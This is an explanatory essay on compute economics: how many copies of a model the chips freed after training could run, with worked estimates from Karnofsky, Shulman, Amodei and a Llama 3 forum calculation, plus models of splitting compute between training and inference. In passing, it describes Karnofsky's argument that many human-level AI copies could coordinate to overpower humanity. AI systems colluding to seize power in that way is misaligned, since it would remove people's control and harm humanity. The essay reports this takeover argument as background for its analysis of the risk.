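# Whether freed training clusters create a sudden surge of AI labor

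## What training, serving and a deployment overhang are

A large language model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic sets those numbers by training the model, which occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Using the finished model also takes chips, but each use needs far fewer. When training ends, the training chips become available for other work. Some writers on AI infer that the developer could immediately use them to run an enormous number of copies of the new model, creating a large artificial workforce almost overnight. Whether they are right depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

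### Why training takes so much more than one answer

During training, a model reads a huge body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips make a forward pass, which runs the text so far through the model's parameters to predict the next token. They then make a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error so that the training program can adjust it. A finished model needs only forward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, according to *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. A token therefore takes roughly three times as much computation in training as in use.

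Most of the gap comes from the number of tokens rather than that factor of three. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, shows this in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) with round numbers for a model of about GPT-4's level: N = 10¹² parameters, D = 10¹³ training tokens, and I = 10³ tokens in a typical answer. Leaving out constant factors, processing the training text takes N × D = 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and one answer takes N × I = 10¹⁵. The number of parameters cancels, so the ratio is D/I, or ten billion. With the factor of three included, the training run took as much computation as thirty billion answers.

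Although one answer therefore takes negligible compute compared with training, all the answers together take a significant amount. In Ord's simplified arithmetic, serving overtakes training after ten billion questions, and he writes that commercial frontier models apparently tend to pass that mark. Epoch AI reached a similar result by starting from total usage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Epoch compared this with about 10 trillion training tokens, each taking three times as much compute, and found that a year of serving used about as much compute as one training run.

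The ratio D/I also indicates what would make the potential workforce bigger or smaller. The standard training recipe raises N and D in step, so a developer who uses a hundred times more training compute gets ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Each answer then takes ten times more compute, and the compute used for the training run could produce ten times as many answers as before. Some developers train a small model on far more tokens than the recipe advises because they expect to save compute on serving. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, compared with ten per parameter in Ord's round numbers.

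Reasoning models have the opposite effect because they write long stretches of intermediate text before they answer, which raises I. Ord points out that if a developer gets its gains by using a hundred times more computing on each task, the same chips can take on only 1% as many tasks at once. Equivalently, the number of copies stays the same and each works a hundred times more slowly.

### Amounts of compute and rates of compute

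People in the field use "compute" to mean both an amount of calculation and the capacity to do it. The amount is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic) or chip-hours, and the capacity in FLOP per second or number of chips.

A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, set reporting thresholds for both an amount of computation and a rate. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running without interruption at 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

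Real clusters run well below full speed. Epoch AI's Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between the two kinds of measure with a formula that amounts to this:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600}$$

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, and they assume 15% to 35% for the main part of training. At their peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (for 16-bit arithmetic) and a utilization of 25%, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours. A developer could finish it in 47 days on 10,000 chips or in under five days on 100,000. Both runs use the same amount of compute, but the larger cluster frees ten times as many chips when the run ends, so a run's size in FLOP does not by itself determine how many copies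 can start work the next morning.

The H100-equivalent is the usual unit for comparing the capacity of whole fleets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines it by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. How fast a chip actually serves a model also depends on its memory and on how many requests it can process together, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may support rather different numbers of copies.

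### What a developer's chips are doing

Denain and Wu argue that the common division of AI compute into training and use is misleading. The final training run produces the released model. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which refines the result. Before that run, companies experiment at many scales, generate artificial training data, do trial runs to reduce the risk of a failed final run, and train whole models that they never release. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) adds the models that a laboratory runs for its own research and monitoring. Development compute is the total for all of this work, including the final run. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs used only a minority of it.

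When a final training run ends, only the chips used for that run, the training cluster proper, come free. Experiments continue on other chips, and a developer who wants to use those for serving has to stop the experiments.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Serving is inference for outside users, whether or not they pay. Laboratories also do a great deal of inference that no outsider sees, some of it during training. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters based on the grades. Much of the computing goes into the attempts. xAI reportedly spent about as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). A cluster doing reinforcement learning is already running many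 instances of the unfinished model.

A copy is one instance of a model working on its own stream of tasks. The model does not have to be trained again for each copy. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats trained parameters the way economists treat an invention, as something any number of users can share at no further development cost. Each running copy does need computing time and memory, but one group of chips that holds the parameters can handle many streams at once, so there can be far more copies than chip groups.

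### Two meanings of "overhang"

The older meaning concerns running models. *Hardware overhang*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. There are then probably many such systems as soon as there is one. If the hardware is still expensive when the software is developed, powerful systems stay rare for a time.

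The newer meaning of "overhang" concerns training models, and it is used in the debate over whether governments should pause or cap AI development. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a September 2023 essay, considers what would happen if a policy held down training compute and then lapsed. The overhang in this sense is the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable, chiefly by scaling up training. If a cap limited training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP while the laboratories' chips could manage 10²⁸, the overhang would be a factor of 100. That factor doesn't measure how many copies of the last model anyone could run.

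Both uses of "overhang" came up in the comments under that essay. A reader objected that much of what people mean by the word is inference, and guessed that GPT-4 had trained on about 10,000 chips and could run on about eight. AI Impacts replied that the word had carried this sense, though less often recently. It called the mismatch between training and inference compute notable because a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the weights being able to run a lot of it. It also doubted that small changes in the mismatch matter much for decisions, since the absolute cost of inference matters more. That caution is fair, because the ratio of training compute to running compute determines how many copies a cluster could support, while the price of each copy's work determines whether anyone will pay for them.

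The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends dropping the term or defining it at every use, because its author asked friends what it meant and got different answers. "Deployment overhang" also has more than one meaning. Anthropic uses it for the gap between the independence its models could handle and the independence they exercise in practice. Here, it means hardware already in place that could run many copies of a model as soon as the model exists.

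Freed training clusters are a special case of a deployment overhang, and the argument for an overhang is most persuasive here. Predicting an overhang generally requires showing that the hardware will be available, but in this case the developer has just used it to train the model.

### The claim in three parts

Ord argues that training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which can run a large number of simultaneous copies once training is over. He cites an estimate of "millions" of copies from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ord says the number matters for governance because the more copies there are, the more a model can change on "the day the new model is ready".

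That argument combines three claims: the workforce would be large, it would appear within days or weeks of the end of training, and it would run on hardware that training had just freed.

Freed training chips, a large number of copies and a sudden arrival don't always occur together. A company that already serves hundreds of millions of people can load a new model onto the chips that ran the old one. It would then have a great many copies very soon, without using the training cluster. Another company might move its training cluster over to customers a few racks at a time over half a year. The added copies would run on freed hardware and might end up numerous, but their arrival would not be sudden. *GATE* notes that developers can release an early version of a model while its training continues, so the day the new model is ready is not a precise starting date.

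### The expansion factor

To see how much freed hardware adds, compare the serving capacity after the switch with the capacity before it. Let S be the compute already serving users and F the compute that the developer frees from training and moves to serving, both as rates and in the same unit. Then

$$\text{expansion factor} = \frac{S + F}{S} = 1 + \frac{F}{S}$$

If a developer serves customers with 100,000 chips and frees another 100,000, F equals S and the factor is 2. If it frees a million, F is ten times S and the factor is 11. Doubling matters a lot to a company and its customers, but fast-growing companies double their capacity anyway. An elevenfold jump in a week would go far beyond that normal growth.

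The formula is simple, but choosing F and S is hard. F could count only the chips used in the final training run, or all the chips the laboratory uses for development, which is a much larger number. In the example, if the million chips were the whole development fleet and the final run used a tenth of them, counting only the final run would lower the factor from 11 to 2. S is also uncertain. Cloud companies serve some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on hardware that Epoch AI says the developers may be unable to redirect to research. Counting those chips in S makes the factor smaller. As a rough guide to scale, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was about evenly split between development and inference for its products, which would cap the factor near 2 even if the company halted all its research.

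The factor also measures hardware, not labor. If the factor is 2 and the new model uses ten times as much computing per task as its predecessor, the company can complete only a fifth as many tasks as before, though perhaps much harder ones.

### What would have to be true

Freed clusters can produce a sudden surge only if F is large compared with S, which is most likely for a developer that trains on a huge scale and has few customers. Developers also choose how large F is. Chips moved to serving are unavailable for the next training run or experiment, so a laboratory racing to build a better model has a reason to keep F small, however many chips its last run used.

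The switch from training to serving must also be fast. Training benefits greatly from having its chips close together in one data center, while inference can be spread over many sites, so a cluster connected well enough for training is also connected well enough for serving. Setting up the software, memory and systems that handle users' requests may still take time. Epoch AI's calculation of the best split between training and inference assumes that laboratories can shift compute freely between the two and foresee demand perfectly, which Epoch AI concedes they cannot do.

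There must also be work for the copies to do that is worth more than it costs to run them. Outside customers might pay for that work, or the laboratory might use the copies for its own research. Ord raises the possibility that the first systems able to match people at a job will need so much inference that they cost more than the people. A developer in that position could have a million chips free right after training and still find few tasks worth running copies on.

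## The calculation from training compute to a workforce

The best-known estimate of the workforce that a training run could leave behind comes from dividing one number by another. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, published it in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. The post argues that AI systems with only human-level ability could still overpower humanity if they coordinated against it, because there would be so many of them. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that argument.

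### One training run and 300 million years of work

Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses facts about brains to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described such a system as a single model that would transform the world if people deployed many copies of it everywhere. This definition does not specify how quickly the copies would appear.

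Karnofsky supposed that around 2036 a developer trains one system that can do more or less anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The training compute could then run a single copy for

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

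He rounds this to 300 million years and describes it as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. That would be over a thousand times the number of people Google or Intel employed, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training compute is ten times what she expected to be available in 2036, and it falls at about the 30th percentile of what she thought training might need under one of her anchors. He chose these values to describe a world in which such AI arrives fairly early. He says her central assumptions would give more copies at a later date. Because her central estimate for running a copy is ten times his, that is true only if training also takes more than ten times the compute he assumed.

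At a 2021 price of about one dollar for 10¹⁷ FLOP, the training run would have cost $10 trillion. If that price halves every 2.5 to 4 years, the run would cost between $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036. Cotra assumed that by 2040 a developer would be willing to spend at most about $100 billion on a single run. Running one copy for a year at the same 2036 prices would cost about $500 to $2,300. If these inputs are right, paying for the training run would be much harder than finding work that covers the cost of running a copy.

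### From years of work to copies running at once

Three hundred million years is an amount of work. The number of copies that can run at the same time depends on the size of the cluster, which follows from the length of the training run:

$$\text{copies at once} = \frac{\text{training compute}}{\text{length of run} \times \text{compute per copy per second}}$$

A four-month run lasts about 10.5 million seconds. To do 10³⁰ FLOP in that time, the cluster must sustain about 9.5 × 10²² FLOP per second. If each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the cluster can host about 950 million copies. A cluster that took a year to do the same run could host 317 million copies, and one that took a month could host 3.8 billion.

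Karnofsky's "about a year each" comes from dividing up an amount of compute equal to the training run, but the chips can keep running after that. The cluster that finishes the training run in four months would deliver his 300 million years of work in four months and three times as much in a year.

Some hardware projections make a cluster of this size conceivable. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* projects that chip manufacturers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even with the chips split among several laboratories and partly used for serving. The estimate ranges from 20 million to 400 million. If Karnofsky's cluster had 100 million H100-equivalents, each would host between nine and ten copies. The projection covers what factories could make, so it doesn't show that any developer will buy that many.

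### Shulman's and Amodei's versions

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, gave a similar estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He said the compute for a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be enough to run "tens of millions, hundreds of millions of human scale minds". Karnofsky's run would cost roughly the same amount in 2036.

Earlier in the interview he reached hundreds of millions by another route, starting from chip production. Factories make tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. He argued that if AI software were as efficient as a human brain, each GPU could do the work of 40 or more people. It could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week, and match the best people in a field rather than the average ones. Ten million GPUs would then do the work of 400 million people. This calculation counts the output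 of the whole chip industry, so it estimates how large an AI workforce could eventually be. It doesn't estimate how much of that workforce would run on one developer's training cluster.

Amodei's estimate of "millions" of copies, which Ord cites, is the closest to the idea of a freed cluster. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that the resources used to train a powerful AI model "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it", which he said matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027. He added that each instance could take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

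Amodei's claim is part of his definition of powerful AI, and he gives no calculation for it. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, repeats the definition with the same date and speeds. Fortune (2026) reported the passage as a prediction that clusters will be able to run millions of instances by about 2027. Amodei copied the wording from 2024, so it doesn't show that he made a new estimate based on 2026 hardware. The "50 million" geniuses in the same essay are a separate figure, from a hypothetical in which "say, 50 million people" appear somewhere in the world, meant to give a national security adviser something definite to assess.

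His "millions" is plausible for some model sizes and speeds. By a rough estimate, humans think at about nine tokens a second, so ten times human speed is about 90 tokens a second and a hundred times is about 900. A cluster of a million H100s, each generating 2,000 tokens a second (a figure for a model with 70 billion parameters), could run about 22 million copies at ten times human speed or 2.2 million at a hundred times. If a more capable model needed ten times as much computation per token, those numbers would fall to 2.2 million and 220,000.

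### A calculation from chips and tokens

The estimate can also start from a cluster that already exists, which removes the need to guess how much computation a human-level mind takes. A writer on an online forum did this with Meta's Llama 3, in four steps:

1. One H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, adding together all the requests it is handling.
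2. If each copy needs 40 tokens a second, one chip can run 2,000 / 40 = 50 copies.
3. Meta trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs.
4. The cluster can therefore run 50 × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies.

The forum writer also used 30 tokens a second in one place, which gives 1.6 million copies. The final step is to assume that a human-level model would have about the same ratio of training hardware to running hardware. On that assumption, about a million human-level workers would be available as soon as training ended.

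A short derivation shows what that ratio depends on. Let D be the number of training tokens, t the length of the run in seconds and r the tokens per second that each copy needs. The cluster gets through D/t tokens a second during training. Because of the threefold gap between training and use, the same chips could generate 3D/t tokens a second if they worked equally efficiently. The number of copies is

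$$C = \frac{3D}{t \times r}$$

The number of parameters cancels, as it did in Ord's comparison of a training run with a single answer. With D = 1.5 × 10¹³ for Llama 3 and r = 40, 1.2 million copies corresponds to a training run of about eleven days. The count is so high because Meta's cluster was very large for a model of that size. With a tenth as many chips, the run would have taken about 110 days, and the chips could then have run only 120,000 copies. Meta was also training a model of about 400 billion parameters at the time. Each copy of that model would take nearly six times as much arithmetic as a copy of the smaller one, so 24,000 chips could run about 210,000 copies.

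The formula also agrees with a similar estimate for GPT-4, which put the number of copies at about 300,000 if each produced ten words (roughly 13 tokens) a second. With Ord's round figure of 10¹³ training tokens and a 90-day run, the formula gives about 290,000.

It is hard to know whether a human-level model would have the same ratio. The forum writer defended the assumption by comparing Llama 3's training text, about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, with the data a child takes in while growing up, about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits. The writer called the two amounts comparable, though the child's is thirty times larger. If a human-level model needed thirty times as much data and its developer bought enough extra chips to keep the training run the same length, the cluster could host thirty times as many copies. A reader pointed out that developers normally use more data to train larger models, which also tends to raise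 the ratio.

### What happens if an assumption is wrong by a factor of ten

All of these estimates assume that the whole cluster is free, that the compute per copy is known and fixed, that one copy does the work of one person, and that memory and networks can support the calculated number of copies. The table shows how a tenfold error in each assumption would change Karnofsky's numbers for a four-month run and the Llama 3 calculation.

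| Assumption | Karnofsky's inputs | Llama 3 on 24,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 950 million | 1.2 million |
| Only a tenth of the cluster is free | 95 million | 120,000 |
| Each copy needs ten times as much compute | 95 million | 120,000 |
| Each copy needs a tenth as much compute | 9.5 billion | 12 million |
| Ten copies do the work of one person | 95 million workers | 120,000 workers |
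| One copy does the work of ten people | 9.5 billion workers | 12 million workers |
| Memory has room for a tenth as many copies | 95 million | 120,000 |
| Memory has room for ten times as many copies | 950 million | 1.2 million |

Errors in the same direction multiply. If only a tenth of the cluster is free, each copy needs ten times as much compute, and it takes ten copies to replace a person, Karnofsky's figure of 950 million falls to 950,000 workers. That is still several times as many people as Google employed. With the same three errors, the 1.2 million in the Llama 3 calculation falls to 1,200, about the staff of a medium-sized company. Karnofsky's conclusion survives these errors because he starts from a cluster of around 100 million chips, but with a cluster of 24,000 they eliminate the surge.

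Memory differs from the other assumptions because extra memory doesn't create extra arithmetic, and the cluster can run only as many copies as the scarcer of the two allows. Copies can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own working memory for the text it has read and written so far. A commenter on the Llama 3 calculation considered a severe case in which a human-level model had 100 trillion parameters and each copy's working memory took up 1% as much space as the parameters. The commenter calculated that a million copies would then need roughly ten million GPUs, however fast those GPUs were at arithmetic. Another commenter replied that well-optimized systems generate text only three to ten times less efficiently than they read it, and expected this to hold for larger models. The first commenter thought that typical requests were short enough to hide the problem. They disagree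 mainly about how much each copy has to keep in memory, which matters most for long jobs.

Developers can partly choose how much compute each copy uses. Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes that a developer might run fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one. He expects the total output to be at least that of several hundred million human-like copies, since the developer would switch only if the alternative did more work. Shulman made a similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he expected large models to act as researchers and managers and hand the easy tasks to swarms of smaller ones. Such a workforce has no single number of copies, so both men are estimating an effective population, the number of people whose work the system could match. Longer reasoning reduces that population unless it improves the work enough to make up for it.

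The assumption that one copy equals one worker is the least secure. Shulman thought AI would begin to speed up research well before any system could match a person in every respect, with thousands of copies of a weaker system doing the work of one researcher. If a thousand copies equal one researcher, Karnofsky's cluster can do the work of 950,000 researchers and the Llama 3 cluster the work of 1,200. In that case, AI labor grows over time as models need fewer attempts per task, and a huge workforce does not appear on a single day.

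Identical copies may also work together better or worse than people do. The forum writer argued that they would collaborate better, because the developer can train one copy on something new and send the update to all of them. Several readers doubted this. A million copies of one model share the same blind spots, unlike a million people, and one reader observed that large groups of copies of existing models hadn't produced anything like a much smarter model. Another asked why a few million more human-level workers would change much in a world of eight billion people, unless the copies were faster or concentrated on one problem.

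Amodei makes a related point in *Machines of Loving Grace* about the limits on what his country of geniuses could do. Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed amount of time, some questions can't be settled without data that nobody has, and laws and habits slow adoption. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He rejects the idea that such AI would transform the world within seconds or days. He thinks AI will find ways around these limits over time, so a million copies might be ready at once while the value of their work arrives over several years.

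### Whether the developer can afford to run the copies

One reader of Karnofsky's essay asked whether the training computer would sit idle after the run or whether the developer would have been renting it. Another described a developer that had spent 99% of its budget on training. That developer could then buy only a hundredth as much compute to run copies as it had used for training. With Karnofsky's inputs, that would be enough for about three million years of work instead of 300 million.

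Karnofsky replied that anyone with twice the resources needed for training could both train the model and run a huge number of copies. He conceded that the first such model might use up everything its developer had. But he thought that a company that could raise money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once the project succeeded. He added that computing keeps getting more efficient, so before long somebody would have twice the resources needed.

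The fundraising argument is persuasive if the model can do a professional's work for a few thousand dollars a year, because investors would then have good reason to pay for more of it. The efficiency argument is weaker support for a sudden surge. If the price of compute halves only every 2.5 to 4 years, a developer with a fixed budget would have to wait that long to afford the second half.

Karnofsky's reply also changes the account of where the workforce comes from. A developer that owns its cluster can keep using it for little more than the cost of power and upkeep, though it gives up the research the cluster could otherwise run. A developer that rents has to pay for every additional hour, and when its contract ends the cloud company can rent the chips to someone else. The chips still exist in both cases, but the renter needs new money to create the workforce, so how soon the workforce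 arrives depends on how quickly the developer can raise that money and sign another contract.

### Whether anyone could manage so many workers

A critic of the takeover scenario doubted that hundreds of millions of new workers could be useful within a year. If the manager of a commodity trading firm suddenly received a hundred, a thousand or a million new staff, the manager would need to write job descriptions, design an organization and appoint layers of supervisors, since no one person can direct a group of that size. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to manage because they all do the same thing, but a thousand office workers are harder to manage because they have to do their tasks in the right order and avoid undoing each other's work.

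The critic also pointed out that turning an invention into a product requires building and revising physical prototypes, running trials, getting approval from regulators and finding customers. Competitors would lobby against the company throughout, and the critic guessed that its lead would last only six months to two years.

The same critic gave several reasons why the problem might be smaller. Scientific research may divide into pieces that need little coordination, more capable AI systems could supervise the others, and companies would have years to develop management methods as they adopted weaker AI systems before the human-level one. The last reason is convincing, but it assumes a gradual build-up. If companies had spent years learning to direct large numbers of AI workers, they would already have a large AI workforce, and a new model would improve that workforce rather than create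 one from nothing.

All of this affects how much useful work the copies do in the first months, not how many copies a cluster can run. It applies more strongly to Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies than to the 1.2 million in the Llama 3 calculation. The critic found Karnofsky's conclusion about takeover plausible even without the larger number.

### Loading the new model onto the existing fleet

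Karnofsky, Amodei and the forum writer all count the copies that could run on the training hardware. A developer that already has customers can also load the new model onto the chips running its previous one. Shulman pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a developer can apply better software to every GPU it has access to, whereas a better chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve the chips already in use.

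Suppose a developer frees 100,000 training chips and each chip can run 50 copies of the new model, as in the Llama 3 calculation. The table compares developers with different numbers of chips already serving customers.

| Chips already serving | Copies of the new model | Share on freed training chips | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.5 million | 91% | 11 |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 50% | 2 |
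| 1,000,000 | 55 million | 9% | 1.1 |

The developer with a million serving chips can run ten times as many copies as the one with 10,000, but its training cluster accounts for only 9% of them. That developer can probably also start its copies sooner, because its serving chips are already set up for users. A large serving fleet therefore makes a sudden, large workforce with the new model's abilities more plausible, while weakening the claim that freed training hardware would supply it.

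If the old and new models need the same compute, 50 million copies of the old model were already running on those chips. Replacing them with 55 million copies of the new one increases the number of copies by only 10%, so total AI labor doesn't necessarily grow by 55 million workers. The sudden change is in what each copy can do. The labor supply could rise sharply without new hardware if the old model could handle only parts of a job and the new one can handle all of it, but the gain is modest if the new model is only somewhat better.

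The developer also has less control over the copies on the serving fleet. Customers decide what those copies do, and the developer would have to cut them off to put every copy to work on its own research. It may not have even that option on chips that cloud companies operate. The training cluster is smaller in this example, but the developer can direct every copy on it without taking capacity from customers. For Karnofsky's scenario, in which one company quickly puts an enormous staff to work on its own projects, the freed cluster matters more than its 9% share suggests.

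## Economic models of how developers split compute

The expansion factor depends on how many chips a developer uses for training and how many for serving. The examples so far took both numbers as given. In several economic models, they instead follow from assuming that the developer wants to spend as little as possible or get the most output from its chips.

### Why costs are lowest when training and inference are about equal

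Ege Erdil made the best-known argument of this kind in 2024, in the Epoch AI essay that compared a year of OpenAI's serving with one training run. Developers can usually trade training compute against inference compute to reach a given level of performance. A developer can train a small model on extra text, as Meta did with Llama 3, so that each answer takes less compute. It can also use less compute for training and have the model reason at length, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt, so that each answer takes more. For simplicity, Erdil assumes that ten times as much training compute lets a developer get the same results with a tenth of the inference compute.

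Suppose a laboratory plans to use 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference. If it trains with 10 instead, it needs only 10 for inference to give users the same performance, and the total falls from 101 to 20. If it trains with 100, it needs only 1 for inference, but the total rises back to 101.

The general rule allows for other rates of exchange. Let β be the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which the developer increases training compute, and α the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that this saves. Starting from training compute T and inference compute I, the developer can move a distance t along the tradeoff without changing performance, and its total compute becomes

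$$C(t) = 10^{\beta t}\,T + 10^{-\alpha t}\,I$$

If T and I are already the cheapest combination, this total has its minimum at t = 0, so its slope there is zero:

$$\ln(10)\,(\beta T - \alpha I) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta T = \alpha I \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

When α and β are equal, training gets half the compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference compute needed a hundredfold (α = 2, β = 1), training gets two thirds. Erdil checks this case with a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. Starting from an even split of 150 and 150, increasing training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and reducing inference by 0.2 lowers the total compute needed to about 283 zettaFLOP. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to about 315.

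The split depends only on the ratio α/β, which would have to be above 10 or below 0.1 for developers to spend more than ten times as much on one kind of compute as on the other. The evidence on the ratio comes from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson. For each technique, they estimated the largest ranges of training and inference compute over which a developer can trade one for the other. Treating the ratio of the two ranges as α/β gives a rough training share for each technique.

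| Technique | Range in training (orders of magnitude) | Range in inference | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on more data than the recipe advises | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning (deleting less useful parameters) | about 1 | about 1 | about 50% |
| Tree search, as in game-playing programs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Many attempts that are expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Many attempts that are cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

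None of these shares is far from half. The bigger weakness is that developers can trade training compute for inference compute only over limited ranges. A developer may have already made every change that saves inference and still use most of its compute for inference. Erdil considers this the most plausible way for his conclusion to fail. Villalobos and Atkinson also note that total inference over a model's life often greatly exceeds training, which suggests that some developers have been far from an even split.

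A developer that misjudges demand also ends up with the wrong split. Suppose it plans for 10 zettaFLOP of training and 10 of inference, but customers want ten times as much inference. It then uses 110 in total, when about 63 would have been enough had it known. Erdil expects training and inference compute to remain roughly equal even though limits on memory speed may slow inference more than training and compute bought later is cheaper, which he treats as smaller complications.

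### From lifetime totals to fleets of chips

T and I are amounts of compute added up over a model's life, but an overhang depends on how many chips are doing each job at one time. If training lasts $m_T$ months and serving lasts $m_S$ months, and chips work equally efficiently at both, the training cluster is proportional to $T/m_T$ and the average serving fleet to $I/m_S$. Then

$$\text{expansion factor} = 1 + \frac{T}{I} \times \frac{m_S}{m_T}$$

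If a developer uses equal amounts of compute for training and serving, but trains for three months and serves for twelve, its training cluster is four times the size of its average serving fleet, and the expansion factor is 5. The freed cluster could do the whole year's planned serving in three months. With the training shares of 37% and 67% from the table above, the factor would be 3.3 and 9. So a developer that follows Erdil's rule can still have a substantial overhang, because it uses its training compute over a shorter period than its serving compute.

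The factor changes a great deal with the timing. In the table below, the unit is the average serving fleet over the model's life.

| Case | Chips freed | Chips serving at release | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady usage | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Usage quadruples over the year | 4 | 0.46 | 9.7 |
| Usage falls to a quarter over the year | 4 | 1.85 | 3.2 |
| The training run takes twelve months instead of three | 1 | 1 | 2 |
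| The next run takes three quarters of the cluster | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The next run takes the whole cluster at once | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If usage grows steadily over the year, most of the serving comes late, so the fleet at release is less than half the average and the freed cluster looks very large beside it. The reverse can happen if customers leave for a newer model, or if usage stays constant but each job needs less compute over time. Epoch AI points out in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that although users pay for inference every time, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly.

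A cluster that trains for three months and then sits idle for nine is a poor investment, so a developer that wants to keep improving its models would naturally choose the last row. A developer could also buy a quarter as many chips and train for a year, if it were willing to release the model nine months later. The factor of 5 therefore applies only if a developer wants to finish training quickly but has no urgent need to start the next run.

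The rule also leaves out compute used for experiments. If T stood for all the compute a developer used for the model, and the final run used a fifth of it, the end of the run would free only 0.8 units instead of 4, and the factor would fall to 1.8.

In Erdil's calculation, the developer has foreseen demand and built a serving fleet large enough to meet it, so the four extra units of compute have no customers. Misjudging demand doesn't do much to produce a surge either. If customers want a tenth of what the developer expected, the ratio of the cluster to the serving fleet rises from 4 to 40, but there is even less work for the extra chips. If customers want ten times as much, and the developer finds the chips to serve them, adding the freed cluster multiplies serving compute by only 1.4. The freed cluster can produce a surge in paid work only if demand exceeds what the serving fleet can handle.

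### Increasing returns and the jump on release

The parity rule keeps performance fixed. A new model normally does better work than the old one, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, used the same tradeoff to calculate how much more output a developer gets from more compute. Let f(T, I) be the output of a model trained with compute T and run with compute I. They make two assumptions. Doubling the inference compute doubles the output, since it pays for twice as many copies, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g. And a developer can divide training compute by any number x and keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by $x^c$. Choosing x = T gives

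$$f(T, I) = f(1,\ I \times T^c) = g(1) \times I \times T^c$$

Output is therefore proportional to $I \times T^c$. They put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. For a fixed total, output is highest when T/I = c, which is Erdil's rule again with c = α/β. If c is 1 and a developer doubles both training and inference compute, from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, output quadruples, with a factor of two from the additional copies and another from the better model.

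The formula also gives a prediction for release day. If the new model took training compute T₁ and the old one T₀, output changes by

$$\left(\frac{T_1}{T_0}\right)^{c} \times \text{expansion factor}$$

A model trained with ten times as much compute as its predecessor would raise output tenfold on the existing serving fleet, even if the next training run took the training cluster at once. With an expansion factor of 5, the total increase would be fiftyfold. If c is 0.5, the tenfold increase would shrink to about threefold.

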